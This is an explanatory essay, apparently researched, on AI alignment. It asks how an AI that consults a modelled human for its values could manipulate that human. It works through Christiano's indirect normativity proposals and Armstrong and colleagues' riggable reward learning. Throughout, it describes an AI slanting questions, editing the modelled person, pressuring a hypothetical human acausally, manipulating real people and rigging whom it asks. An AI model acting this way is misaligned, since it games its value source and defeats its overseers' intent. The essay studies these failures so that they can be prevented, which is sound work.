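# Incentives for an AI to manipulate the modelled human it consults for values

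## How an AI can consult a human inside its own model, and why it might cheat

AI alignment research tries to build AI systems that do what people want. Much of the difficulty is in specifying what people want, since nobody has managed to write human values down as a formula. Some proposals have the AI consult people instead. Usually these are real people who rate its work, but in a smaller group of proposals the AI consults a person who exists only inside its own model of the world. The AI predicts what that person would say about a plan and uses the predicted answer as its guide to what is good.

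An AI that earns its score this way can raise it by finding a plan the person would like better, presenting the matter more favourably, or finding a version of the person who is easier to please. The score alone does not show which of these the AI did.

### The modelled human

A world model is the part of an AI that predicts what will happen, including how people will behave. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Formally, the model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a probability for each possible next state. It can leave out details that its predictions don't require, as a weather model does with the atmosphere, and the same is true of a model of a person.

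Designers do not have to build such a model deliberately. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. An agent whose success depends on what people do has to predict people as well, though neither theorem is about people in particular.

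A modelled human is a person represented in the AI's world model, or in a separate simulator, whose answers the AI uses as a guide to values. Simulations of real individuals already exist and are moderately to quite accurate. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then had a language model imitate each person using the transcript and survey answers. On survey questions whose answers the researchers had withheld, the simulations matched the real person 72.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer scored 59.3%, and the participants themselves repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time two weeks later. The simulations therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching a person's own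 consistency. In games played for real money, however, simulations using the interviews and surveys were no more accurate than those using only a demographic profile.

One reason to consult a modelled human instead of the real person is speed, since a planning program may compare thousands of plans while a person reads one. People also judge badly. The research agenda in *Cognitive Science*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human ratings. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) raises the case of tasks that a human cannot evaluate at all. A faithful copy of the person would have the same failings, so it would judge better only if the designers gave it more time, information or assistance than the person has.

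Asking people questions also changes them. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines an AI trying to learn what someone would pay for a small violin. It could ask one or perhaps two questions before the person's attitude to the violin shifted, tainting further answers. With a good enough model of the person's brain, it might simulate all the answers without asking the person anything.

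### The objective in symbols

Write *a* for a plan and *c* for a consultation, which means one query to the modelled human. Three things fix a consultation:

c = (question, state of the person, circumstances)

The person's state covers memories, beliefs, mood and character. The circumstances are the imagined situation in which the person answers, including the history behind it. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) similarly expresses a simulated answer as a function of the question, the permitted answers and the respondent's demographic profile. Let V(a, c) be the approval, from 0 to 1, that the world model predicts for plan *a* in consultation *c*.

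Suppose the designers settle on one consultation, c₀, and the agent can do nothing to it. The agent's task is then:

choose a to maximise V(a, c₀)

The AI can raise its score only by finding a plan that this person, asked in this way, would rate more highly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes an objective of this form in *Indirect decision theory*, a post on the alignment wiki Arbital. He defines U′(a) as how good he would judge action *a* to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI maximises the expected value of U′(a). His formula has no *c* because the definition itself is meant to specify how the judging is done.

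Now let the agent pick the consultation too:

choose a and c to maximise V(a, c)

This scores each plan by the highest approval that any available consultation will yield for it. In a less obvious version, the agent never selects *c* directly, but its plan affects *c*, for instance because the plan includes talking to the person whom the model represents. The consultation is then a function of the plan, c(a), and the agent maximises V(a, c(a)), so a plan can score highest because of how it changes the consultation. In both versions, the problem arises because *c* depends on the agent's choices.

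Suppose an agent consults a modelled woman, Alice, about whether to keep or sell her house. Asked a plain question, she gives keeping it an approval of 0.6 and selling it 0.3, so an agent that can only ask the plain question keeps the house. If the agent can choose the wording, it can ask whether she would like to be rid of the leaking roof and have the money in the bank, and her approval of selling rises to 0.7. The question may be entirely true, but it leaves out the garden and the neighbours. If the agent can choose the circumstances, it can imagine an Alice who moved every two years as a child and never grew attached to a place, and she gives selling 0.9. If it can rewrite Alice's state so that she simply agrees, selling scores 0.99.

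If no consultation raises approval for keeping the house above 0.6, an agent free to choose *c* sells it, with a recorded approval of 0.99 for a plan that Alice rates at 0.3 without the tricks. Blocking the two more drastic routes would not prevent the sale, because the slanted question alone raises approval for selling to 0.7. If the agent could also produce a modelled Alice who rates keeping the house at 0.995, it would keep the house, but the real Alice's wishes would still play no part in the decision. When the modelled human is pliable enough, the agent can get top approval for any plan, so the consultation carries no information about her.

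### Four faults that look alike

A high score for selling can come from four different faults, and what cures one may do nothing for another.

The model may just be inaccurate. For example, the real Alice would put selling at 0.3, but the model predicts 0.8 because it has too little data about her. The agent did not choose this error, and better data reduces it. Park and colleagues measured eight known distortions, such as biased averages and too little variety among respondents, in simulations built from demographic profiles. They found that interviews and surveys together closed a median of 53.5% of the gap to the real answers.

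Alternatively, the model may be accurate but the question slanted. The real Alice would also say 0.7 to the question about the roof, so the model correctly predicts her answer. Greater accuracy would not fix this, and would help an agent find the wordings that sway her. Economists have seen real people answer this way in surveys, which they have used since the 1980s to measure preferences, including the dollar value of the wildlife lost in the Exxon Valdez oil spill. University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon* summarizes their finding that stated preferences shift with superficial changes to the question, and shift too little when the substance changes.

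In present simulations these two faults compound each other. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared how real and simulated respondents reacted to news-style framings of topics such as crime and health care. The framings moved real people by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but moved one model's simulated people, built from demographic profiles, by 0.64. The paper's own method reduced that to between 0.39 and 0.48, still several times the human figure. Earlier work reviewed in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also found that language models react to changes of wording that don't change people's answers. An agent would therefore find more ways to phrase a question to get a favourable answer from the modelled person than from the real one.

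An experiment that involved no scheming agent shows how much room there is to choose. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 survey participants under 252 combinations of settings: which language model was used, how random its output was, how much of each participant's background went into the prompt, and how the questions were grouped. The correlation between two attitude scales ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. In the human data it was 0.26, though that estimate is imprecise with so few people. The average over all the settings was 0.21, close to the human figure, but an agent that maximises would use the most favourable setting rather than the average.

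If the agent edits its model of Alice, the figure of 0.99 correctly predicts what the altered Alice would say, but the altered Alice corresponds to no real person. This resembles ordinary inaccuracy, since the model no longer matches the real Alice. However, the mismatch comes from the agent's choice rather than a shortage of data, and an agent that can edit the model once can undo any correction. Where the modelled answer is the agent's reward, editing the model is reward tampering, which means an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward.

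Finally, the agent may manipulate the real Alice, for months if necessary, until she wants to sell. An accurate model of her then predicts 0.99 in answer to a plain question, and comparing the model with her reveals no error, because the fault lies in how she formed her opinion. Software can already shift people in this way to some degree. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences.

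### Optimisation is enough

An AI does not need a motive to cheat. Yudkowsky's 2016 entry *User maximization* gives the example of an AI instructed to maximise the probability that the user's instructions are carried out. If those instructions are a variable inside the formula rather than a constant outside it, the designers have told the AI to try to get easier instructions. Alice's agreement likewise becomes an instrumental goal, because the agent can bring it about and doing so raises its score.

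Carroll and colleagues describe a way to check on paper whether an agent has an incentive to control something. The method is to diagram what affects what, then look for a path from the agent's actions to its score that runs through that thing. If a path runs through Alice's state of mind, the agent has an incentive to control it. Carroll and colleagues add that an agent may not act on an incentive, because it may lack the data, training or capacity, and that systems with little power over people will often have no such incentive, because influencing them would be too difficult to be worthwhile. This second point applies less well to a modelled human, who starts afresh at every query. The agent can try a million wordings, whereas a real person would get tired, become suspicious and walk away.

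A small experiment shows the mechanism at work without any hostile instruction. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent on tasks that involved a simulated user. When the simulator's replies varied little, the agent earned higher rewards in training, but its performance with a different simulator rose and then fell. When the replies varied more, training rewards were lower, but performance with the other simulator held steady or improved. The rise and fall is over-optimisation, in which pursuing higher scores from an imperfect judge eventually lowers real quality. The study measured competence at tasks rather than anybody's values, and its outside check was another language model, so it supports little beyond the point about optimisation.

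### What counts as manipulation

Kenton and colleagues, then at DeepMind, offer a working definition of manipulation that fits agents of this kind and does not require intent. An AI's communication is manipulative if a human perceives it and responds in a way that benefits the AI, meaning that the AI does better on its objective function. The human must also respond for at least one of three reasons, which are that the AI has bypassed their rational deliberation, that they have adopted a faulty mental state, or that they are under pressure and face a penalty from the AI for not complying. Requiring a benefit to the AI separates manipulation from mere error.

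The definition is too broad, as its authors admit. It could cover graphic pictures of what smoking does, which may bypass deliberation, and jokes that briefly plant a false belief so that the punchline works. Carroll and colleagues consider further conditions of intent, covertness and harm, but these bring other problems. There is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine. It is unclear how much of a system's working a person must be unaware of before its influence is covert, and calling a change of mind harmful means taking a position on values. Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes as open about its goals and respectful of the other person's autonomy. But researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence stops, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

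The definition is harder to apply to a modelled human. It covers the slanted question and the campaign on the real Alice, but not clearly the Alice with a different past or the edited Alice, because nobody receives any communication in those cases. To include them, one has to widen the first condition to any choice of consultation that affects the answer.

That in turn requires some idea of the answer the person would have given without interference, and a plain question does not always reveal it. In Armstrong's example, the person values the violin differently in the morning, at midday and in the evening, and differently again when the question accurately describes it as handmade. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that a bare question about preferences may be less accurate than one that presents a relevant argument. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a companion to the violin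 post, would limit the AI to short interventions, each the first in its period, to catch a person's reaction before the AI has had much chance to alter it. It still expects answers to contradict one another depending on how and when the question is asked. Someone has to decide which answer counts, and if the agent decides, *c* is again one of its choices.

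## Christiano's hypothetical human who defines the AI's utility function

One way to stop an agent from choosing the consultation is to write all of it down beforehand, as mathematics that the agent's actions cannot alter. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) attempted this. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI its values by reference. The designers point to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of listing what is good (see the reference entry *Indirect normativity*).

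Christiano claimed that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He announced the idea on the forum LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, where he said that you wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition lets people state their objections concretely. One objection in the comments is about manipulation.

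### The 2012 construction

Christiano's definition begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain. The designers might build the model from neuroscience, or record the person's responses to many inputs and take the simplest model that reproduces them. The modelled person then works in a virtual environment with a very powerful computer and an enormous amount of time to think and do research. Eventually the modelled person enters a result at a virtual terminal, and the AI treats that result as its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize.

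This appears to fix the consultation, c₀, completely. The question is what the utility should be, the person's state is the brain model, and the circumstances are the virtual environment. The AI cannot slant the question because it doesn't ask it, and it cannot edit the brain model because the model is part of a definition, not a file on a disk.

Christiano said in the comments that the process would probably output just a number, which the AI would then try to control, rather than a function that scores states of the world. Although a mathematical definition already settles the number, the AI can control it if the person writes a formula that includes the AI. The formula might compute what the AI's program does in a world like ours and score the outcome from 0 to 1. Its value then depends on what the program does, so the AI makes the number high by acting well.

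Nobody runs the simulation, which would take far too much computation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the utility to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly, but which mathematicians can estimate closely without listing any primes. The hope was that an AI could reason about the hypothetical person similarly. An AI as clever as its designers could understand what the definition was for, and could learn about the hypothetical person by watching or questioning real people. It could guess that the person would want humanity alive and plenty of resources left, without knowing what they would conclude after a thousand years.

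It is disputed whether an AI could predict the outcome of the hypothetical human's reflection. One critic argued to Christiano that people's intuitions about mathematical statements are reliable only when the statements have fairly short proofs or refutations, and that a short proof is unlikely to reveal much about the outcome of centuries of reflection. Christiano granted that the AI would almost certainly have no optimal way to predict the result, but he thought an honest attempt would be good enough if the AI was competent at nearer-term tasks such as gathering resources.

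The designers also have to make choices that could change the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that hunger makes its author less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the brain model. But being able to go hungry is also part of why people sympathize with the hungry. The designers also have to decide whose brain to use and how long the simulation lasts. Bad choices would give the AI the wrong values, but they would be the designers' mistakes, not manipulation, provided the AI didn't influence the result.

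### Influence without a causal path

A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* asked whether the AI could use "acausal control" to make the hypothetical human output a definition that is easy to maximise. After further thought, the commenter called this possibility a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the human is supposed to output.

Acausal control means affecting something through what others can work out about you, without any chain of cause and effect. For example, two calculators of the same model in different cities give the same answer to the same sum. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display knows what the other shows. If a calculator could choose how its model does sums, its choice would determine both answers. An AI is in a similar position when someone else is working out what it will do. An accurate prediction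 will match whatever the AI decides, so the AI has a reason to consider how the predictor would respond to each decision, even if the predictor exists only inside a definition.

Suppose the brain in the definition belongs to Alice, from the earlier house-sale example. Before she types anything, she uses her enormous computer to work out what the AI would do under each of two definitions of its utility function. The strict one scores the AI by how well people's lives go, and the easy one gives it a score of 0.99 whatever happens.

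What she finds depends on the AI's disposition. A diligent AI maximises whatever she writes, so under the easy definition it has no reason to do anything for people. A stubborn AI does nothing under the strict definition, but under the easy one, with its score already safe, it gives people some modest help. With invented figures for how well people's lives go, from 0 to 1, the choice looks like this:

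| AI's disposition | People's lives under the strict definition | People's lives under the easy definition | What Alice writes | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 0.6 | 0 | Strict | 0.6 |
| Stubborn | 0 | 0.3 | Easy | 0.99 |

Alice cares about people and not about the AI's score, so she compares the two columns about people's lives. She gives the diligent AI the strict definition, but she gives the stubborn AI the easy one because modest help is better than none. The stubborn AI therefore scores higher, and people are worse off. It gained by being the kind of AI Alice would give in to. It never sent her a message or touched her brain, and it couldn't have, because she is hypothetical.

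She might write the strict definition anyway, in which case the stubborn AI scores 0. Being stubborn therefore has a higher expected score only if the AI thinks the probability that she gives in is above about 61% (0.6 / 0.99).

The AI also has to choose its whole pattern of behaviour, taking into account who might be predicting it. An AI that considered only the effects of its next action would find itself under the strict definition and get to work, since 0.6 is better than 0. But the designers can't easily escape the problem by building that sort of AI, because if the person outputs a bare number, the AI has no causal effect on that number either. An AI that ignored every non-causal dependence would therefore have no reason to try to raise it. Participants in the 2012 discussion had in mind an AI that used updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies and takes account of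 such predictions.

The circumstances in which Alice answers, c₀ in the previous section's notation, were never quite fixed. They include what she has worked out about the AI, which depends on what the AI is like, so the consultation again depends on the AI's own behaviour.

A related worry came up in the comments on *An argument against indirect normativity*, a later LessWrong post. It combines Christiano's proposal with "basilisks", the forum's word for threats that work only on someone who thinks about whoever makes them. One participant agreed that the combination showed a weakness in the approach. A person with centuries to think and a vast computer would have plenty of opportunity to think about someone making such a threat.

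### Keeping the AI out

A second commenter on Christiano's post replied that the program should take no input and output its result blindly, so that the AI doesn't control the simulation. The commenter added that the people inside shouldn't run the outer AI, for the same reason that they shouldn't run any other unsafe AI. The commenter called this a reverse AI box problem, because the box would keep the AI out instead of in.

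Taking no input blocks messages, but Alice may still remember how the AI works, or search through possible programs until she finds ones like it. Christiano answered in the thread that once the people inside are powerful enough, they let the AI in, because this is how they control it. Any formula that scores the AI's behaviour has to refer to the AI somehow.

The second commenter then said that the AI should control the value of the formula but not the people who write the formula. In the example, the diligent AI controls only the value, whereas the stubborn AI also controls which formula Alice writes.

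The first commenter answered that this separation is just a safety heuristic, and that the people inside may modify or discard it. They may partially simulate the outer AI, or reason about what it would do under each definition they are considering, once they understand enough theory to think that doing so is safe. The second commenter conceded the point.

The rejoinder is hard to resist because it would be reckless for Alice to write a goal for a powerful AI without asking what the AI would do with it, yet asking exposes her to pressure. Her best policy may be to predict how the AI would carry out each definition but refuse to reward it for being difficult. If the AI expected her to refuse, it would gain nothing by being stubborn. However, the designers would have to trust her to arrive at that policy and stick to it for centuries, since nothing in the definition makes her do so.

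Exploiting Alice also takes more skill than serving her. The AI can serve her with only a rough idea of what she would want, such as keeping people alive and preserving resources, but to exploit her it has to predict whether this particular person would yield to a specific kind of pressure after a very long period of study. An early AI may be unable to do this, so the objection becomes more pressing as the AI improves.

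### The 2021 version: a chain of later selves

Nine years later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sketched a definition with no virtual environment and no terminal. The report, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is mainly about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI to report truthfully what it knows. For example, an AI guarding a diamond might predict that the camera will show the diamond in place while knowing that a thief has tampered with the camera. The aim is for the AI to report the tampering.

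An appendix to the report supposes that somebody has solved this problem, at least for plain factual questions that a person can understand, and asks how the answers could be used to guide a powerful AI. It proposes asking Alice about the next 24 hours and leaving the rest to people better placed to judge. Asking the AI whether an action is good overall would not work, because the far future may depend on ideas that nobody has today.

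The AI considers many possible futures, most of which contain some later version of Alice. Today's Alice (H₀) asks it factual questions about these later Alices and picks the one whose judgement she would most trust. Suppose tomorrow's Alice gets her dinner only if the AI locks the door. Today's Alice would probably prefer to hand the decision to the one who has eaten. She can also choose someone else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.

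The chosen delegate, H₁, then picks a favourite from the same set of possible futures. Nobody can ask H₁ directly, since H₁ is in the future, so the AI predicts the choice. It repeats the step many times, and finally chooses its action by how much it predicts the last delegate would like it:

H₀ → H₁ → H₂ → … → H_limit

choose a to maximise V(a, c_limit)

Here c_limit is a consultation with H_limit. Because real life is not deterministic, each delegate in a fuller version would choose a probability distribution over successors instead of one person. Christiano and colleagues say that combining the judgements of so many possible people is not straightforward, though they think it can be done. They also suggest that each delegate should judge what is happening in the world as well as choose a successor, with both judgements becoming more refined along the chain.

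The AI does not need to know in detail what H_limit would think. Christiano and colleagues expect it to keep people safe, acquire money and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to work out what they want. An unaligned, power-seeking AI would have to reason similarly about resources for its future copies, so an equally capable aligned AI should be able to do this reasoning too. This assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is compatible with competing for resources, and that people are content for AI systems to put off most of the larger decisions.

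Christiano told a reader who asked about the change that he had revised the definition mainly because of the earlier doubt about feasibility, which was that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. The new version relies on easy predictions about people and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to make. It also fits the sort of questions a realistic solution to ELK could answer.

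A lesser reason was that the 2012 process relies on hypothetical people who are very unlike anyone in the real world, and who might therefore reach bad conclusions, or just different ones from ours. The new delegates live in the real world with an AI defending them. Ideally, they would be indistinguishable from people who will exist, so that nobody would conclude from their surroundings that they must be one of the people responsible for the utility function.

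The comments in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* similarly describe ARC's intended solution as giving people time, space and safety to decide what they value, without replacing that process. The 2012 construction would have delegated that decision to a simulation that nobody runs.

Christiano did not give non-causal influence as a reason for the change, but the change does weaken it. The hypothetical Alice of 2012 knows that she is writing a utility function, so she has something to bargain with. A delegate who believes that she is simply living her life and telling her AI what she would like next has much less reason to wonder how the AI's disposition should affect her answer. Such influence remains possible, however. Christiano would still allow delegates to hand decisions to a digital process that makes predictions about hypothetical humans, which would bring back something like the 2012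 set-up. Later delegates will also know a good deal about the AI they live with.

### What gets through at the first handover

The chain also lets the AI influence the humans it consults by ordinary causal means, which the 2012 definition had ruled out, because the AI's actions would affect the candidates for H₁. If it talks to Alice tonight, for example, the conversation will change tomorrow's Alice. Today's Alice is the only person in the chain whom the AI does not have to predict, so protection against manipulation depends on what she can notice when she chooses her first delegate.

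Alice can find out whether her successor has eaten or been shot, but she may not be able to tell whether somebody has cleverly talked her successor into something. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips in the world. Alice watches it, nothing seems to happen, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful. She can't detect this by asking the factual questions, because the AI's answers need not distinguish a clever plan that she can't understand from random noise.

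Their remedy relies on manipulation rarely succeeding unless someone selects for it. Suppose Alice could have seen any of a thousand adverts and has no strong preference among them, so she is indifferent between the thousand later selves who watched them. If 999 of those selves would rate a future full of paperclips at 0.05, and the one who saw the marketer's advert would rate it at 1, the average is about 0.051, only 0.001 higher than without the manipulation. The remedy doesn't require anyone to understand how the advert works, or even to know that manipulation occurred.

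But the average depends on which futures it includes. An AI that could fill those futures with persuasive adverts would also move the average, and would again be choosing the consultation. Christiano and colleagues want to include futures that differ in what hostile parties do, not only in what the AI does. They admit it is unclear whether anyone could get an AI to answer the necessary questions about what other agents might have done.

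Sometimes the average is wrong. In another of their examples, small changes to the atmosphere slowly drive people mad. Most possible atmospheres have this effect, so averaging over them would make madness look like the proper result of reflection. They would therefore let an argument override the average, such as the argument that one situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. Unlike those whose proposals rely on what a person would have said without the AI's influence, they don't favour whatever would have happened by default, because sophisticated manipulators may already be influencing people in the default case.

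The problem continues after the first handover. Christiano and colleagues compare the chain to a bucket brigade, and accept that small errors at each step could send it off course. If delegates hand over once a day and each handover has an independent one in a thousand chance of corrupting their values, the chance of no corruption in ten years is 0.999 to the power 3,650, or about 2.6%. They reply that people already run this risk, since everyone's choices affect what sort of person they will be tomorrow. That is a fair answer to accidental drift, but it is weaker when an AI is searching for futures that score well, because the search will tend to find whichever errors raise the score.

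The AI might also find it easier to change future people so that they are content with very little than to earn resources for them in a competitive economy. The proposal addresses this by separating the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. If the residents of future A judge future B, making the residents of B easier to please does not raise B's score. This removes the AI's most direct incentive to change people, although a plan designed to persuade the judges could still mislead them.

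Asking delegates to judge another possible world could also make it harder to keep them from noticing their role, since they may well suspect that something unusual is going on. In the later exchange about the 2021 version, Christiano said that ideally the AI would ask each person only about their own future. It would then work out separately whether it could deliver what they wanted, and would favour a different course if it could have served people better that way. The people would not know about this comparison.

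Christiano did not think the strong form of this could work. People may grow wiser and realise that something in their own past was bad, but they have a reason to keep quiet, because if they say so, the AI may choose a different past and they will never exist. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then have little incentive to acquire resources for them, because they would approve of their own future whether or not it did. He saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up the separation between judges and residents, which is meant to prevent manipulation.

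## An agent that chooses whom and what to ask

Both of Christiano's definitions try to settle, before the AI starts to act, how it will consult people. In many learning systems, the agent instead asks questions while it acts, and is already trying to score well on the values it learns from the answers. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out what can go wrong in such systems in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their informants are people outside the agent, but the mathematics also applies to a modelled human, and the problem is worse in that case.

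### A child with two parents

The paper's running example is a child who wants career advice. The child asks one parent, once, and accepts the answer as final. The answer "banker" gives the child the reward function R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, and "doctor" gives it R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will get a reward of 10 under R_B but 1 under R_D.

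Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking her leads to a reward of 10 and asking him leads to a reward of 1, so a child that maximises reward asks its mother. By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses its own reward function, and it learns nothing from the answer because it already knew what each parent would say.

The child doesn't need to be certain of the answers. If a parent says "banker" with probability p, the expected reward from asking that parent is

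10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

If the mother has a 60% chance of saying "banker" and the father a 50% chance, the child's expected reward is 6.4 from asking her and 5.5 from asking him. The formula doesn't account for which parent gives better advice.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

To state the fault generally, Armstrong and colleagues call everything the agent does and observes, from start to finish, a history *h*. A learning process ρ maps each complete history to a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The child has four possible histories, since it can ask either parent and hear either answer. Its learning process gives R_B probability 1 after the two histories in which it hears "banker" and 0 after the other two.

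A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

This calculation takes each history that the policy might produce, scores it by the reward functions the agent would learn from that history, and averages the results. The history therefore determines both how well the agent did and the standard for judging how well it did.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function, and the agent's history is only evidence about those facts. Formally, let μ stand for a possible environment. There must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every history

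P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

The agent's actions affect the right-hand side only through P(μ | h), its belief about which environment it is in. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person's values as a hidden fact for the agent to infer, is meant to have this kind of structure.

Unriggability is a weaker property that concerns only averages. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history *h*. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the agent's expected e(h) at the end does not depend on its policy. Otherwise the process is riggable, and the agent can push the conclusion towards a reward function that suits it.

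What the child believes about its parents determines which of these descriptions fits:

| The child's belief | Expected conclusion if it asks its mother | Expected conclusion if it asks its father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
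| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

When the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact that the child can discover by asking either of them, but no such fact exists when their answers are independent. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child becomes certain of R_B if it asks the mother and of R_D if it asks the father. No fact about the family could favour both, so the child's choice of parent helps to decide the answer. The child can't exploit this while it has no idea what either parent will say.

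### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have shifted them.

The converse holds in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, enlarging the set of possible environments if necessary. The same behaviour is optimal under both. But the constructed reward functions can be peculiar. For the family with independent answers, one version assigns 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D to the environment where both parents say "banker", so the child loses points for doing well as a doctor. The equivalence is algebraic and does not make the original process a sensible way to learn.

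A chess example in the paper shows how an agent can still exploit an unriggable process. A coin flip decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent's reward function normally favours that colour winning. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the reward functions without swapping the colours. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing white is rewarded when black wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, an agent consulting a modelled Alice might be unable to change how often she favours selling her house, but still able to arrange for her to favour it whenever selling is easy.

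Riggable processes allow something stranger, in which the agent chooses a policy that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will still say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now costs 1 point under both reward functions:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by R_B | 9 | 10 |
| Score by R_D | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father earns the child 1 more point whichever career is right. But the child asks its mother, because it would then get 9 points by R_B, compared with 1 point by R_D if it asked its father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

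They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this if it acts optimally, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the optimal agent do it. A relabelling changes the reward functions but keeps the structure of the learning process. So a riggable agent doesn't necessarily sacrifice reward with its original reward functions. In the original example, without the penalty, asking the mother is no worse than asking the father by either reward function.

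The proof constructs the bad case from any riggable process. At some point in such a process, two actions, X and Y, lead to different expected reward functions. The proof relabels the reward functions so that the one expected after X gives 1 for X and 2 for Y, while the one expected after Y gives −1 for X and 0 for Y. Both give Y one more point than X, but the agent still chooses X because it compares the 1 it would get after X with the 0 it would get after Y.

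Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. Money one step north of the agent was worth 10 under R_B, and a stethoscope one step south was worth 1 under R_D. The father stood one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. The researchers took the mother's answer as correct and compared each agent with one that used a counterfactual reward function, defined by what she would have said if the agent had gone straight to her.

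When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent could predict the mother's answer. It still walked to her and back before taking the money, because its learning process required her answer to be on record. It scored 9.5, whereas going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.

An agent can manipulate a consultation by avoiding it. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, its learning process gave each reward function a probability of one half, so taking the money scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own estimate. Under the correct reward function, taking the money scored −0.1, and fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

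When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2, but its true average was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked the mother.

Uninfluenceable learning prevents all this, but it is hard to specify. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to be able to correct an AI later, and it means designers have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent".

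### From two parents to thousands of wordings

A modelled human makes rigging easier because the agent can learn the answers in advance. In the example where the parents' answers are independent, the child expects a reward of 5.5 whichever parent it asks. Suppose it has accurate models of both parents and can question the models privately before the official consultation. The probability that at least one parent will say "banker" is three quarters, and in that case the child officially asks that parent. Its expected reward rises to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75. The parents haven't changed, but the process is now riggable because the child knows what each will say before choosing whom to ask.

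The same applies when an agent consults one modelled person but can choose how to word the question. If each of ten wordings is independently as likely to produce "banker" as "doctor", an agent that tests them all before choosing one has an expected reward of 9.99.

A penalty for each attempt no longer provides much protection either. Suppose that only one wording in a thousand produces "banker". Each attempt then has a 0.001 chance of gaining 9 points, so an agent should keep trying as long as the penalty per attempt is below 0.009 points. With the grid's penalty of 0.1 per move, it would not try even once. With a penalty of 0.0001 per query to the model, it would need a thousand attempts on average, for a total penalty of 0.1. After 5,000 attempts, its chance of having found a suitable wording is over 99%.

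The wording of a question may even include the answer. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password. The algorithm indirectly earns its reward when the user enters the correct password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

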